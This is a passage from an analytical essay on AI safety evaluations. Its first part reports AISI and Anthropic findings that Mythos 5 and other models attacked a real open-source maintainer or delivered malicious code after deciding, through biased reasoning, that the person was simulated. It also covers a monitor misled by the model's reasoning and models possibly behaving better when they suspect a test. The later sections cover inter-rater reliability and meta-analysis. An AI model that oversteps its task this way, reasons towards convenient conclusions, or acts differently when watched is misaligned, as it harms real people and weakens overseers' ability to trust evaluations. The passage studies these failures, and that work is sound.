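| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

For Mythos 5.1, the two rates differ by a factor of about a hundred. Much of that gap may come from scoring. Anthropic counted a run as soon as the model faked an identity, while AISI's figure covers only the last stage of an attack. Opus 4.8 reached that last stage in 8% of AISI's runs but created a fake identity in 27%, which is much closer to Anthropic's 39%. (Opus 4.8 also ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rates may be higher.)

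Anthropic advised caution about its absolute rates. The AI model running the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour, which pushes the rates up, and Anthropic does not know how often real users create such impossible tasks. In every harmful run, the tested model had also correctly concluded that some or all of its surroundings were fake. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, at least for Mythos 5, which came out worst in both sets of tests.

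The agreement between AISI and Anthropic is evidence, but weaker evidence than agreement between two groups working independently, because they discussed their findings as they went and used some of the same tools. Both used versions of Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating test environments, so if Petri makes unconvincing environments, both sets of results are less reliable. AISI had Claude Opus 5 both run the simulations and classify the results. It has shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

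### What both found

Both organisations concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was slanted towards whatever would let it finish the task, which AISI calls motivated reasoning and Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, which appeared in about 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, so the maintainer must be an AI planted by the exercise. But a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. Other arguments were circular. They assumed that the exercise must have a solution and that this was the only route left, and concluded that the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

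Every bad argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 were just bad at weighing evidence, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. It also made these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, after studying the same transcripts more closely, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. It regretted making strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

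The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. On the transcript of Mythos 5's earlier incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% after Anthropic removed the reasoning. In AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, however, reading the model's reasoning helped monitors, so access to reasoning can push a verdict in either direction.

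When AISI resumed the real incident with seven models, six of them, including Mythos 5, frequently kept attacking in situations where, if asked, they said that this would harm a real person. But when AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

### Better training or better recognition of tests

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested in October that improved alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' better behaviour. Anthropic's September assessment gives the evidence for a similar claim. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and one without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the variation Anthropic usually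 saw between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misconduct.

Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from midway through training Mythos 5 and continued from there with a wider set of alignment exercises. It scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, across 12 simulated scenarios. The midway checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with more alignment exercises about 2.8. Because the last two both came from the midway checkpoint, the comparison is good evidence that training changes how the model behaves in tests. But the scores can't rule out that the extra exercises also taught the model what an alignment test looks like.

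AISI says it "cannot confidently attribute the decrease" to better alignment, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The two positions are compatible, since AISI doesn't claim that awareness caused the improvement and Anthropic doesn't claim that training explains all of it. The reported disagreement is mostly about how much can be concluded from the test results. AISI also had little information about how Anthropic trained the models, so it could not check the training explanation directly.

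A model may suspect that the people and systems around it are simulated, and so treat an attack as harmless. This tends to make test results look worse than its real behaviour would be. If the model suspects that someone is testing its conduct, the results tend to look better than its real behaviour would be. These two suspicions are easy to confuse, and both can occur in a single run.

Some arithmetic shows why a lower rate fits both explanations. Suppose a model suspects an alignment test in a share a of runs. It misbehaves at rate u when it has no such suspicion and at rate w when it has. The evaluator observes

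observed rate = (1 − a) × u + a × w

Suppose a model behaves unsafely less often when it recognises that it is being tested. Its observed rate of unsafe behaviour could then fall either because better training made it safer when it doesn't recognise a test, or because it became better at recognising tests. The rate when it doesn't recognise a test matters most for real use, and better recognition doesn't lower that rate.

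The formula also gives the recognition rate needed to explain the whole gap between the two models. If suspicion stops misconduct entirely, w is zero, and Mythos 5's observed rate of 60%, with suspicion in 2% of runs, implies a u of about 61%. For Mythos 5.1 to have the same u and still score 0.3%, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. That seems high but is possible, because the same tool generated all the scenarios and one recurring giveaway could expose nearly all of them. A model can also suspect a test without writing that down. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned an alignment test, although the question itself may have prompted some of them.

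Anthropic has measured models' awareness of being tested in its own audits by examining their internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the figures. This awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the newest model, Mythos 5.2. If the 35% applied to AISI's challenges, recognition alone would have cut the rate of attacks only from 61% to about 40%. The audits used different scenarios, so this is a rough guide at best. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how common awareness is but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction.

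Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but AISI's own results suggest that 0.3% gives too favourable a picture. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 almost never delivered an attack in the 100 simulated challenges, yet both were among the six models that frequently kept attacking when AISI resumed the real incident. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the resumed runs began with an attack already under way and AISI counted preparation alone as continuing. Still, the results suggest that a model that behaves well when it starts a simulation from the beginning may behave worse in a messier situation.

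### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An evaluator could use the same model throughout and vary how much the exercise looks like a test. One version might contain obvious giveaways, such as messages that seem AI-written, while another might use material from real projects. For each version, the evaluator would measure how often the model suspects a test and how often it misbehaves.

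If training explains the improvement, Mythos 5.1's rate should stay low as its suspicion falls. If recognition explains it, the rate should climb towards that of Mythos 5. If both contribute, it should end up in between. Running Mythos 5 through the same versions would show how much the changes in realism affect a model that rarely suspects an alignment test.

Making a test more realistic can affect both a model's suspicion that the world isn't real and its suspicion that its conduct is being tested. The model may become more careful because the victims look real, and less careful because the exercise no longer looks like an alignment test. These effects could cancel out, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that awareness made no difference. Evaluators would do better to vary the two suspicions separately, for example by keeping the outside world equally convincing throughout and changing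 only the signs that someone is testing the model's conduct.

AISI already has some of the tools. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. According to UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, the software behind those tests makes a simulation look more like real deployment and makes models less suspicious.

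The closest existing evidence may be Anthropic's replays of its own incidents, because the transcripts came from the real internet. Anthropic stopped each transcript just before a harmful step and let different models take the next turn. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 held back from that step about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. On a transcript from an unreleased research model, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time and Opus 5 almost never. The improvement in Mythos 5.1 therefore looks more robust than the one in Opus 5, though the two looked nearly identical in AISI's challenges. Anthropic warns that a single turn taken after another model's actions does not reliably show what a model would do from the start.

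### When the model says it is only a simulation

AISI recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. It bases this on the July incident, in which Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated and attacked on that basis. OpenAI has also found such claims in 0.76% of the traffic it examined from its models' real internal work. If a model makes this claim in real settings as well as fake ones, an evaluator can't use it to dismiss what the model did.

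One could reasonably object that a model that correctly recognises a simulation and then attacks a simulated person has harmed nobody, much like someone playing a video game. Anthropic partly agrees, and considers the conduct less worrying when the environment is recognisably simulated. But it is also concerned when a model infers that aggression is acceptable in a simulation, since models may not be able to tell reliably when they are in one.

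GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case. In 89% of AISI's simulated runs, it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replayed incident because they could not be confident of the results. They still reported the 32%, noting that the attacks broke the limits of the task even within the simulation. Both decisions seem right, because the attacks show that the model will ignore its instructions under some conditions, but 32% is a poor estimate of how often it would attack real people.

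An evaluator will tend to reach more cautious verdicts if it follows AISI's advice and also discounts good behaviour when a model suspects an alignment test, rather than taking the observed rates at face value.

### Why shared data may not settle it

AISI and Anthropic could disagree even if they had identical transcripts, tools and test results, because each would combine the results with what it already believed. In Bayesian terms, the odds of an explanation after seeing the evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is under that explanation as under its rival.

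Suppose one evaluator starts out 80% confident that training explains most of the improvement, and another starts out 30% confident. If low rates in simulations are equally likely under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither evaluator should change their confidence, however many more simulations they run. An experimental result with a ratio of 3 in favour of training would raise their confidence to 92% and 56%. To reach 90%, the first evaluator needs a ratio of 2.25, while the second needs 21.

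Anthropic starts from the view that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier Claude models, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. An outside evaluator could reasonably give Anthropic's experience with earlier models less weight, especially since the company's pre-release testing did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

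Two evaluators who agree on how likely a model is to be safe may still reach opposite verdicts. If both put the chance at 85%, an evaluator who considers a missed danger three times as bad as a false alarm should clear the model, because that weighting requires only a 75% chance of safety. An evaluator who considers a missed danger nine times as bad should flag it, because the required chance is then 90%.

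A risk estimate can also worsen without changing the decision to release a model. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents, but still released the model. Someone who would accept only a "very low" risk could agree with every finding in the card and still oppose the release.

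## Measuring how far evaluators agree

Two evaluators have to rate many of the same cases without consulting each other to show how often they disagree, since a single disputed release shows only that they can. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which their ratings match beyond what chance would produce.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

Suppose two raters read the same 100 transcripts of an AI agent. They agree that 90 are safe and 2 are unsafe. They disagree on the other 8, with each rater marking 4 unsafe that the other marks safe. Their percentage agreement is therefore 92%.

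That sounds better than it is. Each rater marked 94 transcripts safe, and two people who gave out 94 "safe" labels at random, without reading anything, would agree about 89% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two raters gave the same label, and p_e is the share on which they would match by luck alone, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. In the example, p_e is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887, and kappa is about 0.29.

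Now suppose both raters mark 46 transcripts safe and 46 unsafe, and again split 4 and 4 on the rest. Agreement is still 92%, but chance would produce only 50%, so kappa is 0.84. Both examples have eight disagreements, but that is a much worse result in the lopsided set, where random labelling would produce only about 11, than in the balanced set, where it would produce 50.

Safety tests usually resemble the lopsided set, because most transcripts contain nothing unsafe. Kappa falls as unsafe transcripts become rarer, even if the raters are just as accurate. Suppose each rater catches 90% of unsafe transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. Kappa is then 0.72 if half the transcripts are unsafe, and 0.41 if one in twenty is. On one popular scale, anything above 0.6 counts as "substantial" agreement. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*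 (2016), Zapf, Castell and colleagues advise caution with such cut-offs for this reason, and warn that values from different studies may not be comparable.

Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh. Two experts may pass most transcripts because they correctly recognise them as safe, but kappa gives no credit for agreement due to expertise, as *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* points out. One alternative, Gwet's AC1, assumes that chance produces much less agreement when one label dominates. The choice of measure matters a great deal when flags are rare:

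| Both safe | Both unsafe | Split | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Flags that the other rater also made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 46 | 4 and 4 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 92% |
| 90 | 2 | 4 and 4 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 33% |
| 90 | 0 | 5 and 5 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0% |

The counts in the bottom row are from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, in which Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) compared several measures on 14 such sets. They regard a low kappa alongside high agreement as a paradox, and recommend the B-statistic, which is about 0.90 for the bottom row. But the two raters in that row never flag the same transcript, so kappa's −0.05 is more useful to anyone looking for rare dangers, and the last column is clearer still. The B-statistic may be reasonable for a clinic that wants to know how often two doctors agree about patients in general. If evaluators publish the four counts,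 readers can calculate whichever measure they want.

A small pilot by Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, shows how percent agreement can mislead. An AI judge graded 54 outputs from three models responding to 18 prompts. On whether an output posed a safety risk, the judge matched Reynolds's labels 72.2% of the time. Giving every output the most common label would have matched 79.6%. Kappa was 0.14, and the judge matched none of the 11 labels that indicated a risk. The 95% interval for kappa was wide, from −0.09 to 0.33, because 54 outputs from 18 prompts carry less information than 54 unrelated cases. Reynolds wrote both the prompts and the labels, so the pilot is better evidence that percentages can mislead than that this judge is bad.

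### Several evaluators and numerical scores

Kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of them, and compares the disagreement they show (D_o) with the disagreement that chance would produce (D_e):

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Alpha is also about 0.29 for the lopsided set of 100 transcripts. On a graded scale, it can give more weight to a large disagreement, such as "low risk" versus "critical", than to a small one.

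Alpha also works when some ratings are missing, as long as at least two evaluators rated each case. In simulations, Zapf and colleagues deleted half of the ratings at random, and alpha stayed within 1% of its true value on average. Another measure, which drops every incomplete case, was off by more than 20%. But missing ratings in AI testing are rarely random. Developers decide who tests an unreleased model, and some annotators in the government institutes' joint exercises marked hard cases "not applicable". If the hard cases are missing, alpha will overstate how far the evaluators agree.

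Exact agreement is a poor measure for numerical scores because several people will seldom choose the same number, even if their numbers are close. When Zapf and colleagues had four pathologists assess 50 breast cancer samples, the pathologists agreed 96% of the time on one broad grouping but only 10% of the time on the growth rate of the tumour cells, which they gave as a number.

For scores, statisticians measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored. Suppose evaluator A gives five models scores of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and evaluator B gives them 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Because B scores every model exactly 10 points higher, the version that measures only consistency is 1, while the version that requires absolute agreement is 0.83. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen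 (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, since a gap between them indicates that one evaluator is systematically more generous.

Consistency between evaluators is enough for choosing the safest of several models. Judging models against a fixed threshold requires absolute agreement, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains for a very different kind of rating. If the threshold in this example is 55, the evaluators disagree about whether the fourth model meets it, even though they are perfectly consistent.

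The measure also depends on how much the models differ. If A's scores were 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42, and B's were again 10 points higher, absolute agreement would fall from 0.83 to about 0.05, because the models' scores would be much closer together while the gap between the evaluators stayed the same. Competing frontier models often have scores that are close together.

### Separating the model from the evaluator

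Generalisability theory, which psychologists introduced in the 1960s, extends this idea to several sources of variation at once. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, the model's own level, the evaluator's generosity, the difficulty of the task, the interactions between these, and random noise. An interaction between model and evaluator means an evaluator's methods bring out more in one model than in another. AISI had fuller access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning than to GPT-5.5's, which could have had this effect.

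Suppose evaluators A, B and C each test a hypothetical model, Heron, once on a set of simulated attacks and report success rates of 20%, 35% and 50%. C's result may be the highest because its methods produce higher success rates with every model, because its tools happen to suit Heron, or by chance. These explanations call for different remedies, but no statistical method can separate them using only these three scores, because all three contribute to the same spread.

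Testing a second model, Osprey, would help:

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Osprey, if C gets more out of every model | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Osprey, if A's tools suit Osprey and C's suit Heron | 70% | 55% | 40% |

Luck could also have produced the bottom row, so each evaluator has to repeat its tests. If A's score for Osprey stays near 70% every time, luck is not the explanation. Even a large study can lack these repeats. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analysed 14,400 automated essay scores but had only one for each combination of conditions, so it could not separate the most complex interaction from noise.

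In a crossed design, every evaluator tests every model on the same tasks, several times. With four models, three evaluators and three repeats, this takes 36 runs of the whole test, but three evaluators are still too few to show how much evaluators in general differ. If their leanings follow a normal distribution, the true spread could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate. Studies often treat raters as a random sample from an infinite pool of interchangeable people, as *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* did. Government institutes are few and not interchangeable, so it makes more sense to estimate each one's leaning.

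Evaluators can sometimes find the cause more cheaply by reading each other's logs, as the three institutes did in the first joint exercise.

The theory also shows what more testing can achieve. Write V for the variance from each source, with m for model, e for evaluator and t for task, and n for the number of evaluators, tasks or repeats (r). When comparing models, the error variance is

V_error = V_me / n_e + V_mt / n_t + V_met / (n_e × n_t) + V_noise / (n_e × n_t × n_r)

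and the reliability of the comparison is V_m / (V_m + V_error). More tasks shrink every term except the first, which is the interaction between model and evaluator. With a single evaluator, reliability can therefore never exceed V_m / (V_m + V_me), however many tasks it runs. A comparison with a fixed threshold has further errors, because the evaluator's general generosity and the difficulty of the tasks no longer cancel out.

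Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this limit for AI judges that score chatbot answers. The study crossed 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts) with nine judges and three repeats, for about 350,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a well-known set of chat questions, the limit for a single judge was 0.60. Three of the nine judges were included to test the method, and one of those was deliberately weak. With only the six current judges, the limit rose to 0.798, just short of the conventional standard of 0.8, and reaching that standard took five judges. On the other three sets of questions, one current judge could reach it. When Anand compared only ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four sets.

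The algebra also applies to government institutes, though these figures don't. If an institute's tools favour one model, doubling the number of tasks won't remove that advantage.

Anand also found that, at first, the software answered 99.8% of the repeated requests with an exact stored copy of the earlier answer instead of a new judgment. The judges would have looked perfectly consistent if Anand had not checked the identifiers on the responses.

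### Four evaluators on 2,160 episodes

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had AI agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. The 2,160 episodes came from 90 tasks, two agent models, four arrangements of safeguards and three repeats. Four automatic evaluators then scored every episode:

- Native scoring compared the final database and the agent's required actions with the correct ones.
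- An AI judge read the transcript and decided whether the agent had succeeded.
- The same judge did this again with the company's policy document.
- A simple rule checked whether the agent had changed the database if, and only if, the task called for a change.

The judge without the policy gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. Native scoring marked 1,007 episodes as failures, and the judge passed 929 of those. Im's counts imply a kappa of about 0.07 between the judge and native scoring, barely better than chance.

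Disagreement alone could not show which evaluator was wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand. Measured against their labels, the judge wrongly passed an estimated 40% of all episodes and wrongly failed 2%. In 11 of the 120, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling an ineligible booking. The judge passed all 11, even when it had the policy document, while native scoring and the simple rule caught all 11. The rule's success is less informative than the judge's failure, because the rule flags every unexpected change and each of these episodes contained one.

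A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 without the policy document. It passed none with the document, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the two people considered entirely correct. The document made it stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones.

The two people also disagreed about whether the agent had complied with policy. They gave the same label to 65.0% of episodes, with a kappa of 0.32. After meeting to settle on a clearer criterion, they independently labelled the episodes again. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly to 0.31 because both people now marked more episodes compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance. AC1 rose from 0.32 to 0.60, so whether the meeting helped depends on which measure one trusts. No automatic evaluator judged compliance better than a rule that marked every episode compliant.

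### Three safety judges with different blind spots

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three AI models built to recognise harmful text: Meta's LlamaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. These three judged answers by five open models to 346 harmful questions. Each of the five answered every question with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic, and with unrelated documents.

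LlamaGuard and WildGuard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66. ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two were 0.47 and 0.48. The share of answers that each judge flagged shows where they differed:

| | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

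The judges are not interchangeable, even though their overall rates are close. A developer that used only ShieldGemma would conclude that its model almost never helps with fraud. This may be partly because ShieldGemma checks text against four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, and none of them names fraud. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not close this gap. Evaluators should report agreement separately for each kind of harm, because a single kappa would not show the gap.

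### Agreement without accuracy

Evaluators can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 transcripts are unsafe, and both raters flag the same 4 and miss the other 6. Kappa is 1, but the raters have missed 60% of the unsafe transcripts. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a possible case of this when they read some of the answers themselves. The safety judges had not flagged some answers that they probably should have, typically ones about historical events and nonviolent crimes.

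*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often AI judges share mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

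A standard formula converts shared errors into an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli found a φ of 0.391, so nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. On a different task, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much as 3.5 independent ones. Applying the formula requires knowing the right answers to at least some cases, because φ is calculated from the judges' errors. The 100 people also disagreed among themselves about some ambiguous pairs, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

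Shared mistakes matter most when an AI judge grades a similar model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Some judges also significantly overrated models from their own developer. An evaluator could check for these biases by having people, or a judge from another developer, grade a sample of the same transcripts.

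Repeating a test does not reveal a steady error. If the Singaporean institute had rerun its uncorrected mathematics test, for example, it would have got much the same low score. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found similar errors among 21 AI judges, which had to choose the better of two answers and saw each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%, yet both scored above 0.95 for consistency when they repeated their judgments. Repeating the judgments with the answers in only one order would not have exposed the bias.

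## Pooling numerical results from several evaluators

When several evaluators have measured the same property of a model, a reader may want one figure that uses all their results. Suppose three evaluators attack the safeguards of the hypothetical model Heron. The developer gets a harmful answer in 4 of 200 attempts (2%), a government institute in 18 of 200 (9%), and an outside auditor in 30 of 150 (20%). Adding these up gives 52 successes in 550 attempts, or 9.5%. That figure depends on how many attempts each evaluator made, and it doesn't show how much their success rates differ.

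Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from separate studies, was designed for this problem. Medical researchers use it to combine clinical trials, and Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, publishes a handbook on it. In the handbook's main chapter on the subject, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) describe most of the methods as variations on a weighted average. They also warn that a meta-analysis can seriously mislead, and that sometimes it is better not to do one.

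### Weighting by precision

The analyst first expresses every result on a common scale, as an effect size. In medicine this usually compares two groups of patients. Heron's tests have no comparison group, so the effect size can be the success rate itself, written as log odds. If x of n attacks succeed, the log odds y and their variance v are

y = ln(x / (n − x))

v = 1/x + 1/(n − x)

The variance v measures how much y would move by chance if the evaluator repeated the test. Log odds are convenient because chance errors in a rate are lopsided near 0%, since the rate can't fall any lower. Each result gets a weight w = 1/v, so more precise results count for more.

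| | Developer | Institute | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 4 of 200 | 18 of 200 | 30 of 150 |
| Log odds, y | −3.89 | −2.31 | −1.39 |
| Variance, v | 0.255 | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| Weight, 1/v | 3.9 | 16.4 | 24.0 |
| Share of total weight | 9% | 37% | 54% |

The auditor made the fewest attempts but gets the most weight. On this scale, precision depends mainly on the number of successes, and the developer had only four.

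The weighted average is Σwy / Σw, or −1.95, which converts back to a success rate of 12.4%. Its standard error is 1/√Σw, or 0.15, and the 95% interval runs from 9.6% to 16.0%. None of the three observed rates falls inside that interval.

This is the common-effect estimate, which assumes that all three evaluators were estimating the same underlying rate and differed only by chance. If that were true, pooling would be an easy way to gain precision. Here the assumption is plainly wrong, and it is the reason the interval is narrow.

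The log odds are also undefined if an evaluator records no successes, a weakness that matters for safety tests. Deeks and colleagues warn that such methods can be unreliable for rare events, perhaps even at rates of one in ten, so the figures for Heron are approximate.

### Measuring the disagreement

Cochran's Q tests whether luck could explain the spread:

Q = Σ w × (y − pooled y)²

If all k evaluators were estimating the same rate, Q would average k − 1, which is 2 here. Q is 24.6, and chance would produce a value that high about once in 200,000 times. The developer's result accounts for 14.8 of it. A large Q is good evidence of heterogeneity, which is variation beyond sampling error, but a small Q is much weaker evidence of agreement, because the test often misses real differences when there are few results.

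I-squared expresses the same information as a share:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

I² for Heron is 92%, meaning that about that share of the variation between results comes from something other than chance. It doesn't measure how far apart the results are, though people often read it that way. If every evaluator made ten times as many attempts and got the same rates, I² would rise to 99%, but the gaps between the rates would not change.

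The size of the gaps is what tau-squared measures. It is the variance of the underlying rates across evaluators, on the log-odds scale. DerSimonian and Laird's method, the simplest of several, estimates it as

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw² / Σw)

For Heron that is 22.6 / 24.9, or 0.91, so τ is 0.95.

A random-effects model allows for real differences between evaluators by giving each one its own underlying rate, drawn from a distribution with some average and a standard deviation of τ. The weights become 1 / (v + τ²). Since τ² is much larger than any of the three values of v, the weights are nearly equal, at 29%, 35% and 36%. The pooled estimate is 8.0%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 21%.

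The estimate fell by about a third without any change in the data, because the developer's low result gained weight. Heron's estimate would exceed a 10% limit under one statistical model but not the other. Evaluators therefore need to choose the statistical model before they see the results. Deeks and colleagues add that nobody should use a heterogeneity test such as Q to make that choice.

Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if τ² were known, and three results are too few to estimate τ² well. A common correction, by Hartung, Knapp, Sidik and Jonkman, widens the interval to between 0.4% and 65%. In a similar medical example, with three studies and an I² of 90%, Deeks and colleagues think the corrected interval is likely to be too wide and the uncorrected one too narrow, and they advise reporting both.

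All these intervals describe the average evaluator. For the range in which a new evaluator's underlying rate might fall, statisticians use a prediction interval:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

M is the random-effects average, SE its standard error, and t a multiplier from the t-distribution. Deeks and colleagues now recommend k − 1 degrees of freedom, which makes t 4.30 and gives an interval for Heron from 0.07% to 91%. Under the older rule of k − 2, t is 12.7 and the interval runs from almost 0% to almost 100%. Deeks and colleagues recommend prediction intervals only for about five or more results. The three tests show beyond reasonable doubt that the evaluators differ, but they provide almost no information about what a fourth evaluator would find, and more attempts by the same three would hardly help.

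### How laboratories treat discrepant measurements

Metrology, the science of measurement, has the same problem. When several laboratories measure one object, their results often differ by more than their reported uncertainties can explain. Metrologists call the missing uncertainty "dark uncertainty" because no laboratory can detect it from its own data alone.

In *Titanic overconfidence*, Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026) reanalysed measurements of lines about 13 nanometres wide, like those on computer chips. Two kinds of electron microscopy gave 12.9 ± 0.3 and 13.4 ± 0.2 nanometres, and X-ray scattering gave 12.6 ± 0.3. A random-effects model gave a width of 13.0 ± 0.8. A model that assumed a common value gave an uncertainty up to five times smaller.

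The 12.9 and 12.6 results are compatible, so someone who had only those two could have felt justified in pooling them into about 12.75 ± 0.2. That range excludes the third result. Dixson and colleagues therefore advise treating a few results as inconsistent unless there is separate evidence that they agree. The same caution applies when two AI evaluators report overlapping intervals.

Physicists have struggled with the gravitational constant for more than two centuries. Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant of Gravitation*, examined 16 measurements whose spread was about four times the typical stated uncertainty. Q was 198, where about 15 would be normal. One traditional remedy, the Birge ratio, multiplies every stated uncertainty by √(Q / (k − 1)), which is 3.6 for these data. The other adds a random effect for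 each experiment:

result = true value + laboratory effect + measurement error

For Heron, the Birge ratio is 3.5. Using it leaves the estimate at 12.4% and widens the interval to between 5% and 29%. The random-effects model is usually the better choice for AI evaluators, because the Birge ratio doesn't change the weights. Suppose the developer automates its attack and makes 20,000 attempts, still with a 2% success rate. The common-effect estimate, with or without the Birge ratio, drops from 12.4% to 2.4%. The random-effects estimate drops only from 8.0% to 7.3%. Developers generally have the most computing power, so under the common-effect model they could outweigh everyone else's results simply by running more attempts. Possolo, Koepke and colleagues, in *Decision Tree for Key Comparisons*, state the principle that no result should dominate just because its stated uncertainty is small.

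Metrologists also have rules for running a comparison, and these may be more useful to AI evaluators than the formulas. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) oversees comparisons between national laboratories. Under its *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), the organisers register a comparison before measurements begin. For the main international comparisons, the protocol also sets out how they will calculate the reference value. Under BIPM's guidance on length measurement, the coordinating laboratory asks a participant to check a result that looks odd but gives no figures, so the participant can correct a blunder but cannot keep guessing at the right answer.

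The government AI institutes did nearly the opposite in their first joint exercise, openly comparing logs and correcting code until their scores converged. That was sensible because the exercise was meant to find errors. A blind check is better for learning whether evaluators agree, because people tend to stop looking for mistakes once their result matches everyone else's.

Metrologists disagree about when to exclude outliers from a reference value. Under BIPM's *WG-MRA Guidance Document GD-3*, an outlying result stays in the report but does not count towards the reference value. Possolo and colleagues object to excluding a result only because it is far from the others, and want a documented, substantive reason. Leaving out distant results also makes the remaining laboratories look more consistent than they are, as *Interlaboratory comparison of particle filtration efficiency testing equipment*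 (2024) notes for filter testing. For AI safety, Possolo and colleagues have the stronger case, because the most distant result may come from the only evaluator that found a working attack.

### Hierarchical models of AI tests

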